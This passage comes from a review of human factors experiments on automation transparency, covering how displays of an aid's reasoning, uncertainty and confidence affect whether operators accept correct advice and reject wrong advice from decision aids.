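Bhaskara reports that students using the simplest display accepted about 76% of the agent's correct recommendations and rejected about 55% of the wrong ones. These rates rose to about 87% and 67% when the display included reasons, and to about 89% and 81% when it also included uncertainty. The statements about uncertainty therefore mainly improved the rejection of wrong recommendations. Response times and workload didn't differ significantly between the displays.

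These are among the best results for transparency in the literature. The display helped people reject bad advice even more than it helped them accept good advice, whereas some displays only make people agree more often. But the conditions were favourable. Although the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, the information supporting them was always accurate, so the students could check the recommendations against it. On a real ship, a failed sensor could corrupt both the recommendation and the information supporting it.

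### RoboLeader and the limits of giving reasons

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concentrated on Level 2 in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Their participants, mostly students, supervised a convoy of three vehicles with help from an agent called RoboLeader. Each person completed three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader recommended a detour around a possible danger six times per mission, and two of the six recommendations were wrong. Messages from a commander gave participants the information they needed to recognise the wrong ones, such as news that a danger had passed. Participants also had to spot hostile figures on the vehicles' cameras and answer the commander's questions.

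In the first of two experiments, the researchers divided sixty people into three equal groups. One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation to change route. The second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog. The third group saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind the reason, such as one hour or six hours.

People who saw no reasons for RoboLeader's recommendations accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. The average fell to 1.14 when RoboLeader gave a reason, but rose to 2.65 when it also gave the age of the report. Eight people accepted all six wrong recommendations, and six of those people were in the group that saw no reasons.

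The second experiment had sixty new participants. The map now marked dangers on the detour as well as on the planned route, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer, listing the events on both routes and how much weight it had given each. This time, out of six wrong recommendations, people accepted an average of about one whether or not they saw reasons, and 1.5 when they saw the age of the reports. None of these differences was statistically significant.

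The table shows the averages from Mercado's and Wright's experiments, converted into the measures introduced above. The values of d′ (how well people told right advice from wrong) and c (negative for people who lean towards accepting advice) are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

| Experiment and display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
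| Mercado: plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Mercado: with reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Mercado: with reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Wright, sparse map: no reason | 93% | 46% | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Wright, sparse map: reason | 91% | 81% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Wright, sparse map: reason and age of report | 94% | 56% | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Wright, fuller map: no reason | 69% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
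| Wright, fuller map: reasons | 68% | 85% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Wright, fuller map: reasons and age of reports | 74% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

With the sparse map, seeing the reason made people much better at rejecting wrong advice and hardly changed how much right advice they accepted, probably because they knew what to check. Someone who reads "Dense Fog" with RoboLeader's recommendation needs to remember only whether the fog has cleared, rather than every message from the commander.

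With the fuller map, people rejected most of the wrong advice even without reasons, so the reasons had few errors left to prevent. But they also rejected almost a third of the right advice, and giving reasons didn't reduce this error, although there was plenty of room for improvement. The extra information on the map seems to have made people more sceptical but no better at judging the advice. Without reasons, they chose the right route 13.2 times out of 18 on average, compared with 14.1 for people with the sparse map. The comparison is rough, because different people took part and the fuller map also made the choices more complicated.

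Wright and colleagues interpret the acceptance of wrong advice as complacency. It is certainly misuse, but their instructions for the sparse map make it hard to tell how careless it was. They had told participants that RoboLeader's detour was at least as safe as the original route, so a busy person who couldn't recall whether the fog had cleared could reasonably accept it. Showing RoboLeader's reasons may have helped more by removing that doubt than by reducing complacency.

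It is also unclear why showing the report's age did harm. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that too much information would overload people. Participants who saw the age tended to report less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. The researchers concluded that the age was ambiguous, since a six-hour-old report of fog may or may not still be true. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether participants found it ambiguous. The age may instead have made the report look more thorough, or led people to judge it by its date when they should have checked the commander's messages.

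Participants' ratings would have misled the designers. With the sparse map, the group that performed best gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust score, 54 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that saw the age of the report gave it the highest, 62. Participants also rated the system less usable when it gave only a reason than in either of the other conditions.

Showing the reasons did not noticeably worsen performance on the other tasks. All three groups with the sparse map found about 45 hostile figures, and the group that saw only the reason raised fewer false alarms than the group that saw none. However, the simulation paused while participants considered each recommendation, which removed much of the conflict between reading and watching. The situation awareness results resemble those from the mule experiment. Seeing RoboLeader's reasoning did not significantly improve participants' answers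 to comprehension questions, even though Level 2 is supposed to support comprehension.

### The critique of the SAT model, and the reply

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed this evidence in 2020 and concluded that it would be premature to accept the model as verified (meaning that displays embody the model) or validated (meaning that its predictions come true). They argue that failures of verification make validation hard to judge. If two laboratories both say they tested Level 3 but showed people different things, their results can't be combined to judge Level 3.

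Bhaskara's review shows how much the displays varied. At the level above reasoning, the mule experiment added predicted resource use, Mercado's added uncertainty, and Wright's added the age of a report. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to Mercado's work, separated predictions from uncertainty. Wright and colleagues described the report's age as more reasoning, so their experiment doesn't contradict the claim that Level 3 information helps, but it does show that "more transparency" can mean quite different things.

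Skraaning and colleagues also found displays that showed the same content at more than one level, and they report that a 2020 review by Bhaskara and others had independently noticed such inconsistencies. The mule's display seems to be an example, since Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues list the strongest current influence on the mule's reasoning under Level 1, although reasoning is supposed to be Level 2. The model itself makes such confusion likely, because in Bhaskara's summary of the 2014 report, the agent's past performance appears under both Level 2 and Level 3.

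Another complaint is that some experiments lack a baseline. In Mercado's and Selkowitz's experiments, even the least transparent display contained Level 1 information, so the results can show what reasons or predictions add to it, but not whether Level 1 is worth showing. Wright and colleagues did have a group that saw only a notification, but they varied only the agent's reasoning.

Skraaning and colleagues found few measurements of situation awareness, which the model is named after, and the effects were weak. Several of the experiments had not measured it. Skraaning and colleagues accept that the evidence on performance and trust is stronger, though they call it "fickle".

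The model's supporters have been more positive. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. That is too strong, since performance sometimes did not improve in Wright's experiments, which Chen co-authored and the laboratory published the same year.

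Chen's 2021 slides come closest to answering the critique, although they do not mention the complaints about inconsistent levels and missing baselines. Chen reports significant gains in performance and better trust calibration, without significant increases in workload. Chen also notes that researchers had applied the model to a range of systems, including robot swarms, a helicopter cockpit and a fake news detector. But Chen cautions that the effects of uncertainty information on trust vary, and that predictions may lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. Chen adds that culture matters, citing a comparison of American, Taiwanese and Turkish participants in which the Taiwanese were more inclined to accept recommendations from an opaque agent.

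Supporters could also argue that the displays should vary. Chen and colleagues said from the start that the information an operator needs depends on the situation, and a soldier with a mule needs different predictions from a student with a fleet of drones. This is a good defence of the model as a checklist, because a designer who asks what the agent is doing, why, and what will happen next is less likely to forget something important. But it weakens the model as a theory. If designers can decide what counts as Level 3 in each experiment, they can always blame a bad result on the display rather than the model. Mercado's results show that a particular set of reasons and warnings helped students choose plans, but not that dividing information into these three levels made the display good.

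### What a fair test would need

To test the model itself, researchers would first have to define what belongs to each level. They could ask people who had not designed the screen to sort every item on it into levels, and revise the definitions if the sorters disagreed. They would also need a baseline screen that shows only the recommendation. Because the levels are independent in the model, some screens should show predictions without reasons, and others reasons without the current state. Showing or omitting each of the three levels gives eight possible screens. With twenty people per screen, the group size in Wright's experiments, the study would need 160 participants.

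The comparison should also separate facts about the agent from facts about the task. The reasons in Mercado's experiment included the speed and capabilities of the vehicles, which would help anyone choose a plan even if no agent had mentioned them. A control group could see the same facts in a plain table. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from better information about the vehicles, not from understanding the agent.

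Experiments should display some wrong reasons, as would happen after a sensor failure, and should not pause the task while people read. Bhaskara recommends directly measuring situation awareness and the accuracy of people's mental models since, according to the model, displays improve decisions by improving both. Experimenters could then check whether the people who made better decisions also understood the agent better.

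The test needs enough participants to measure how often people reject bad advice, because each person in Wright's experiments received only six wrong recommendations.

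## Experiments that show operators the reasons for advice

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run experiments that partly meet this need. In several experiments, each person received between ten and 25 wrong recommendations with each display. The more detailed display shows how the automation reached its advice, so someone who reads it carefully can find the automation's mistakes.

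### The vehicle-management task

In these experiments, participants do the task mentioned earlier, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. A map shows each vehicle's route and its scores for time to arrive, ease of discovery and fuel use (lower is better). Another window shows the weight of each of these three capabilities on this mission. The right choice is the vehicle that scores better on the capabilities with the greater combined weight.

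The participant first has to correct the scores. Four symbols on the map stand for environmental factors, such as rain or traffic. Each symbol has a letter showing which capability it affects and a number to add to or subtract from that capability's score. A factor counts only if it lies on a vehicle's route.

A decision aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and offers the vehicle it ranks first as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Sometimes it omits a factor or gets the size of a factor's effect wrong, such as by counting a 14-minute delay as 10 minutes. An example with invented numbers shows how one such mistake can lead it to recommend the wrong vehicle.

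| Capability | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Better vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to arrive | 45% | 30 | 38 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 45% | 62 | 50 | 2 |
| Fuel | 10% | 40, plus 12 for a storm on its route | 46 | 2 |

Vehicle 2 is better on capabilities worth 55% of the total, so it is the right choice. If the Recommender misses the storm, it compares fuel values of 40 and 46, calculates that vehicle 1 is better on capabilities worth 55%, and recommends vehicle 1.

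The low-transparency display shows the participant the recommendation and a table with larger rows for more important capabilities. The participant has to work out the whole answer to find the mistake. The high-transparency display adds the Recommender's assessment of each capability and the bar graphs described earlier, which also show how much the Recommender added or subtracted for each factor. In the example, vehicle 1's fuel bar would show 40 and have no storm symbol above it.

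This display meets the second premise of the argument for disclosure, but the participant can spot a mistake in the graph only by comparing it with the map. The participant must then work out whether the mistake matters, since some are harmless. For example, if the time to arrive had a weight of 80%, vehicle 1 would be the right choice despite the missed storm.

Nearly all the participants are students. They practise on 20 missions without the Recommender and then complete over a hundred more, usually for a small performance bonus. After each mission they learn whether they and the Recommender were right. Operators in the field may not find this out for a long time, if ever.

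### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice rejected

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled results from six experiments that compared the two displays on this task, four earlier ones and two of their own from 2025. With high transparency, people accepted more of the correct advice and were better at telling correct advice from wrong (a higher d′). They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the Recommender. They also made correct decisions faster, found the work less demanding, and rated the aid as more trustworthy and usable.

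This is the pattern of display A in the worked example above. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, for instance, high transparency raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 85% to 91%, but the share of wrong advice that they rejected only from 72% to 73%. Over 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, people would make nearly five more correct decisions, almost all of them by accepting correct advice.

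In a short summary for practitioners, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Tatasciore and colleagues write that greater transparency "improves human accuracy of automation use". That is true of the pooled result, but they do not mention there that the improvement comes from the cases in which the automation was right, so a designer could easily miss this.

The pooled result also comes from one laboratory's task and display. All four of the earlier experiments in the pool found that high transparency improved sensitivity, so the pool appears to leave out a 2021 experiment on uncrewed vehicles by Bhaskara, Loft and others. In that experiment, more transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling it from correct advice. Pooling nearly identical experiments makes the result easier to interpret, but it can't show how often displays of reasons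 backfire.

The two 2025 experiments were less favourable than the pooled results, and neither found a significant overall effect of the display on sensitivity. In the second, each participant worked through three blocks of 50 missions. In the last block, participants with the high-transparency display discriminated better than those with the low-transparency display, but there was no such difference in the first block. People may need practice to develop a quick way of reading the graphs. In the first experiment, the display switched unpredictably between missions, which may have prevented participants from developing one.

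Showing the reasons for advice may help most when people distrust the aid. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Everybody saw bar graphs of its final scores, but only half saw which factors had gone into them. Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and accepting good advice counted as a hit only if that judgment was correct.

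With the simpler graphs, people had fewer hits when the aid was less reliable. The detailed graphs removed this difference and raised hits overall from 88% to 94%. They had no overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. People with the detailed graphs rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but only 65% from the more reliable one.

Gegoff and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign that people scrutinise an aid less when it is usually right. The theory of monitoring predicts this, but the evidence here is weak because the effect of reliability did not differ significantly between the two kinds of graph, and each user of the more reliable aid received at most twelve wrong recommendations.

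### Reasons without a recommendation

The high-transparency display could help just because it contains useful facts about the vehicles. If so, people should benefit from the same facts without advice. Some researchers expect them to benefit even more, because a recommendation may tempt them to stop thinking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. One group saw no graphs, a second saw only the final scores, and a third also saw the factors and numbers behind them. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations, 82.5% of which were correct, and 60 without.

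Students chose the right vehicle on 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. When they had recommendations, students who also saw graphs did better than those who didn't, choosing correctly on 91% of missions. When they had no recommendations, the graphs made no significant difference. The researchers had predicted that graphs would help more when students had no recommendations.

This result does not establish that the graphs help only alongside recommendations. A benefit can be significant in one condition and not in another even if the two benefits are about the same size, and in a direct test the difference between them was not significant. The result does count against showing the reasons while withholding the advice. Students given both did better than the Recommender alone and better than students usually do unaided.

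Correct decisions took longest at the middle level of disclosure, where graphs showed only the Recommender's final scores. They averaged 19.9 seconds, compared with 14.2 without graphs and 15.7 when the graphs also showed how the Recommender had calculated the scores. Participants who saw only final scores had to redo the calculations to check them. They also reported a higher workload and less trust in the system than participants who saw the calculations.

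After each decision, participants who had graphs said whether the graphs' information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely without a recommendation, but the difference, though statistically significant, was only one percentage point.

The graphs contained a mistake on about a third of the missions, so a score of 93% means that participants recognised nearly four in five of the inaccurate graphs, and more if they misjudged any accurate ones. Students can therefore find most of the Recommender's mistakes when they have up to a minute per mission and know that they will be asked about accuracy. In many of the other experiments with this task, participants aren't asked whether the graphs are accurate.

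### A reason for suspecting a ship

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested a written explanation in a very different task. They recruited people online to steer a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, which made the hostile one hard to pick out. Participants could make between five and 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

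From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship whose movements best matched a hostile pattern. Half of the 126 participants also saw a sentence explaining why, for example that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

People found the hostile ship and named its behaviour about half the time without the aid and 75% of the time with it. The aid itself was 87% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion, unlike the students in the vehicle task.

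The explanation raised participants' average trust in the aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. When the aid was wrong, people with the explanation followed it 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people without the explanation, a difference that was also not significant. The aid was wrong only about twice in each person's 16 aided rounds, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

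The participants do seem to have read the explanation, at least at first. Their time per move rose from 1.7 seconds just before the explanation appeared to 2.3 seconds on the move when it appeared, while the other group showed no such slowdown. Patton and colleagues suggest that the information was not what people needed, or that tracking six ships left them too little mental capacity to use it.

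The content of the explanation was probably also a problem. The aid chose a ship by counting its suspicious moves, and the explanation gave the same count. Even when the aid picked an innocent ship, the explanation accurately described the evidence against it. A low count might have raised doubt, but only in someone who knew how high the count should be for a hostile ship. Changing course was a better test, since a ship on patrol would not follow, but the explanation gave people no hint of this.

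### Do operators check the reasons?

An operator who sees the automation's reasons may use them to check its advice, or may feel that checking is no longer necessary. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) ran a vehicle experiment in which they could observe this checking. Participants could pay to verify the advice with a calculator, and some decisions carried a higher financial risk than others.

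People with the more transparent display checked the advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The display also eliminated the extra time people otherwise took over high-risk decisions. The researchers consider the reduction in checking a benefit. This is reasonable if the display served the same purpose as the calculator, because participants then made decisions that were about as good with less checking. On a real ship or aircraft, the reduction would be less welcome if operators gave up an independent check and relied on a display that used the same faulty data as the automation.

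On high-risk decisions, participants verified the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but their workload was also higher.

Tatasciore and colleagues tried to encourage careful reading by letting people decide when to see the reasons, since people who ask for information presumably value it and so should be more likely to study it. In their two 2025 experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose the high-transparency display on each mission. They chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and carried no penalty. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it and 16 always did. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than either fixed display did.

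Participants tended to choose the detailed display for missions they rated as harder. In the first experiment, they rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. The average rating was 5.5 out of 10 for missions on which they chose the detailed display and 3.9 for the others. Mistakes on high-risk missions cost participants more of their bonus, but they chose the detailed display on 40% of those missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

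People may have seen the display mainly as help with a difficult calculation. This result would be odd if they were using it to protect themselves from the Recommender's mistakes, because protection is worth more when mistakes have worse consequences. Wanting help with the calculation would also explain why they accepted more good advice without catching more of the bad, since they would read the Recommender's working to follow it and might never compare it with the map.

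The experiments can't show whether the display helped on the missions for which people requested it, because those missions were also harder. An experimenter could find out by granting a random half of the requests. The missions with granted requests would then be as hard, on average, as those with refused requests, so any difference in accuracy would be due to the display.

The results of an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, were slightly more favorable to letting people choose whether to see the information. Participants requested it on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, with similar accuracy. Letting people choose may save time over making them read everything, even if it doesn't improve their decisions.

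#### Less time, more feedback and different people

If people neglect the reasons because they are busy, a clear display might be especially valuable under pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle decision. With less time, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy, but it didn't offset the effect of the shorter limit. In an earlier experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, transparency also didn't make up for the demands of a second, manual task.

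In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received feedback on whether their trust in the Recommender was appropriate. If it wasn't, the feedback told them to take their time and check the displayed information carefully. This did not make their use of the advice more accurate, with or without high transparency. The high-transparency display did improve accuracy in the same experiment, so there was room for improvement. Like the word "Verify" on the screens of Skitka's students, which did not reduce their omission errors, the feedback told people to check without making checking easier or more rewarding.

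The benefit of transparency also depends on a person's attention control, which is the ability to concentrate on what matters for a task and ignore what doesn't. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency helped people with more of this ability use advice more accurately but did not help people with less of it. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when some operators don't benefit.

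This doesn't establish that attention control was the cause, because people who do well on such tests may also be more motivated or better at arithmetic. The paper may also describe the same people as Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which used the same three levels of transparency and also tested attention control. If so, it isn't independent evidence.

### Why wrong advice still gets through

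Reasons may simply reassure people, who then agree with the advice because it comes with a neat graph. The rise in trust and agreement fits this explanation. So does an experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, in which people followed a collision-avoidance aid more after learning in the instructions which information it used.

Some people must also have used the graphs to find mistakes, so reassurance can't be the whole explanation. If high transparency had only made people more willing to agree, then as they accepted more of the correct advice (91%, up from 85%), they would also have rejected less of the wrong advice (about 61%, down from 72%), assuming the bell curves of signal detection theory. They still rejected about 72% of the wrong advice, so the mistakes they found with the graphs roughly offset their greater willingness to agree.

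Perhaps the mistakes are too hard to find. To notice a missing symbol, a person has to check the factors on the map against the graph, which is easier for someone with good attention control. In earlier experiments, the displays that best helped people reject wrong advice required less searching. RoboLeader's "Dense Fog" showed people which fact to check, and the statements about uncertainty in Mercado's experiment identified the doubtful factor. The vehicle task's graphs contain the necessary information, but people have to find the missing symbol themselves.

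But the students who had to judge the accuracy of the graphs recognised most of the mistakes. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, people with the detailed graphs took an average of 13.5 of the 60 seconds available to make a correct decision. Many of them could have checked more thoroughly, so difficulty does not by itself explain why they stopped.

They may have stopped because more checking wasn't worth the effort. This fits with people choosing the detailed display for fewer than half of the missions and using the calculator less when the display was more transparent. Even the growing "bias" towards agreement may be sensible. In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, c moved from −0.30 with low transparency to −0.48 with high. The averages imply a d′ of about 1.8. With an aid that is wrong on 20% of missions, the best c under the formula given earlier is about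 −0.8 if both kinds of error are equally bad. By that standard, participants agreed with the aid too rarely at both levels of transparency, and high transparency moved them closer to the best c. If accepting wrong advice were four times as bad as rejecting good advice, the best c would be zero, and the same shift would move them further from it.

Researchers often can't tell whether participants' decisions are biased because they haven't given participants enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour. Only ten had given participants enough information to support the claim. In the 2025 vehicle experiments, participants heard that the Recommender was "highly reliable" but not perfect, and they received no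 figure for its reliability. They could estimate it from the feedback, but someone who overestimated it after a run of good advice would agree with the Recommender too often without being careless.

Saving effort doesn't fully explain the results either. If people were sensibly saving effort, they should have wanted the detailed display more often when the stakes were higher, but they did not. A further experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by varying the display and the stakes and recording where people look.

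| Test | If reasons reassure | If mistakes are hard to find | If people are saving effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the graphs with ones that look as detailed but can't reveal mistakes | People accept more advice, right or wrong | No more agreement than with low transparency | No more agreement, once people learn that the graphs are useless |
| Raise the penalty for accepting wrong advice | People look no longer at the graphs | People look longer but discriminate no better | People look longer and discriminate better |
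| Track people's eyes when they accept wrong advice | They look at the graphs without comparing them with the map | They compare the two and miss the mistake | They hardly look at the graphs |

Changing the stakes is the most useful of these tests because it distinguishes people who can't find the mistakes from people who don't try. Loft and colleagues found that people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the risk was high, as expected if they had been saving effort. But Tatasciore and colleagues varied the risk in the same way and found no effect on which display people chose or how much wrong advice they rejected. The test should measure d′ (how well people tell wrong advice from right) as well as rejections.

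Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their 2023 data whether people failed to check the detailed graphs or checked them and didn't understand them. They recommend tracking eye movements, or covering parts of the display so that participants have to uncover what they want to read.

The answers in that experiment could help explain why participants accepted wrong recommendations. Participants could accept the plan and call the information accurate, accept the plan but call the information inaccurate, or reject the plan. When the recommendation was wrong, someone who chose the first option had missed the mistake, while someone who chose the second had noticed that something was wrong but misjudged whether it mattered. If most people who accepted wrong recommendations had missed the mistake, designers should make mistakes stand out, for example by marking any factor on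 a route that the Recommender has not counted. Marking would do little good if most had noticed a mistake but misjudged its importance. The display would then have to let the operator correct the mistake and see whether the recommendation changes.

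## Experiments that show operators reliability or confidence

The graphs in the vehicle-management task show how the aid reached its advice, but the operator has to find the mistake. A designer can instead state how likely the advice is to be right, which takes only a second to read. Stated reliability is a single figure for every case. For example, a ship's officer might learn in training that a collision-avoidance aid is right 90% of the time. Confidence information is the aid's own estimate for each suggestion, such as "60% confident". A graded alarm gives similar information for warnings, for instance with an amber light for a possible danger and a red light for a probable one.

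Stated reliability can help an officer decide how sceptical to be in general, but not tell good suggestions from bad ones, because the figure is the same for both. If both kinds of error are equally bad, then by the formula given earlier, someone with a d′ of 1.5 should set c at about −0.7 for an aid that is right 75% of the time and about −2.0 for one that is right 95% of the time.

### Reliability stated in advance

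People often misjudge an aid's reliability when they haven't been told it. Skitka's students, for example, guessed too low. The 2025 paper *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) varies how much experience users have with a system and how noticeable its errors are, and evaluates the sensitivity and calibration of their reliability estimates. Estimates are sensitive if they rise and fall with the true reliability, and calibrated if they match it. Someone who guesses 65% for an aid that is right 80% of the time and 80% for one that is right 95% of the time is sensitive but badly calibrated, and stating the true figures would correct the calibration.

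Operators need many cases to learn an aid's reliability from experience, even if they count every error. Over 20 cases, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes two errors on average, and one that is right 80% of the time makes four. But the better aid will make four or more errors in about 13% of such runs, and the worse aid will make two or fewer in about 21%. Learning an aid's reliability is harder still if it changes. The 2026 paper *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses whether 60 people noticed when an aid that had been right 75% or 90% of the time lost 5% or 10% of its reliability without any alert. A reliability figure learned in training would not help then, and might make operators slower to believe the aid had changed.

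A reliability figure can also mislead. An officer told only that the hypothetical collision warning described earlier was "95% reliable" would probably expect nearly every alarm to be real, even though most were false.

Some experimenters have told participants why an aid makes mistakes, rather than how often. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, with an automated aid that made its own detection. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

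So explaining why the aid might err reduced disuse but could also encourage misuse. Perhaps an explanation lets people treat an error as an exception instead of a sign that the whole aid is broken. The students could in principle have used the explanation to work out which slides to doubt, but it gave only a general reason for errors and did not identify the slides where they occurred.

A plain warning about AI error may make people more watchful without making them think much worse of the AI. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors in an AI's classifications, compared with 82% of those who were not warned. Among the participants who noticed errors, the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly (24% and 21%).

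The effect of stating an aid's reliability is harder to isolate. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment, participants knew the vehicle aid's reliability before they started, but they also saw after each mission whether the aid had been right. No group used the same aid without a stated figure, so we can't tell how much participants learned from the figure and how much from seeing the results.

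### Confidence in each piece of advice

The most encouraging result for showing operators an aid's confidence case by case comes from a flight simulator study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect icing and respond to it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, as one might expect of pilots who knew the original diagnosis was doubtful.

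*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* helps explain this success. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. A common strategy among the pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice. This worked well on average, although it meant rejecting the 25% that was right.

Two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, from 2017 and 2019, found no such benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an aid that also indicated how strong its evidence was. The aid gave a numerical rating in the 2017 study and a percentage or a likelihood ratio in the 2019 study. A ratio of 39:1, for example, corresponds to 97.5% if the two colours are equally likely beforehand. None of these formats improved people's use of the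 aid, so confusion about percentages or odds probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Pharmer and colleagues tested two kinds of disclosure with their ship-steering task, and only the second was a confidence display. In the first experiment, 72 students learned from the instructions that the aid took navigation rules, safety and efficiency into account. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that this information made people follow the aid more, especially when it suggested a left turn, which went against the rule they had learned.

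This conclusion is weaker than it looks. Pharmer and colleagues compared their students with those in an earlier study by Wickens and others, not with a randomly assigned control group, so the two sets of students may have differed in other ways. The aid had also changed, because the earlier version did not take the rules into account. The figures reported for the earlier study are inconsistent too. Students in the new experiment followed 61% of the correct suggestions to turn left. The earlier rate is given as 48% in one place, which makes this a large gain, and as 63% in another, which makes it a small loss. The figures may cover different sets of trials, but Pharmer and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They also first report that the new students steered more safely than the earlier ones, and later that this improvement was not confirmed.

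Their second experiment did have a proper control, since only half of the 56 students saw a confidence percentage beside each suggestion. The aid gave lower percentages and was wrong more often on harder problems, where turning left or right would be almost equally safe.

| Problem | Suggested turns | Confidence displayed | Suggestions that were right | Suggestions followed (both groups) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
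| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Students who saw the confidence figures followed 75% of the suggestions, compared with 72% for those who didn't. For wrong suggestions, the rates were 61% and 51%. Neither difference was significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in safety or trust.

The displayed percentages varied by only 15 points, while the aid's true accuracy varied by 41. A student who saw 78% on an easy problem had some reason to consider overruling a suggestion that was certain to be right. Higher percentages did go with higher accuracy, so an attentive student could have learned what the figures meant, but 32 suggestions were probably too few for this.

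### An experiment with calibrated labels

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, avoids this problem because its confidence labels were exactly right. The 131 participants were undergraduates who received course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. Each completed 200 missions in the vehicle-management task, half with the low-transparency display and half with the high-transparency display. The aid was right on 75% of the missions.

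For 67 of the participants, each recommendation was labeled "somewhat confident" (60%) or "highly confident" (90%). The other 64 saw no labels. In each block of 100 missions, the aid was right on 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" recommendations and 45 of the 50 "highly confident" ones.

If people used the labels to decide when to read the explanations, as the researchers hoped, the labels and the graphs would help more together than separately.

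Participants responded to the labels but did not make better decisions overall. They accepted 89% of the correct advice with labels and 88% without, and rejected 72% of the wrong advice with labels and 73% without. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.98 with labels and 1.99 without. Decision time, workload, trust and usability did not differ significantly either.

| | No labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
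| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice that was right | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 |

(The values of d′ for the separate labels are a little low partly because of the adjustment for people who made no errors, which has a larger effect when there are only a few wrong recommendations.)

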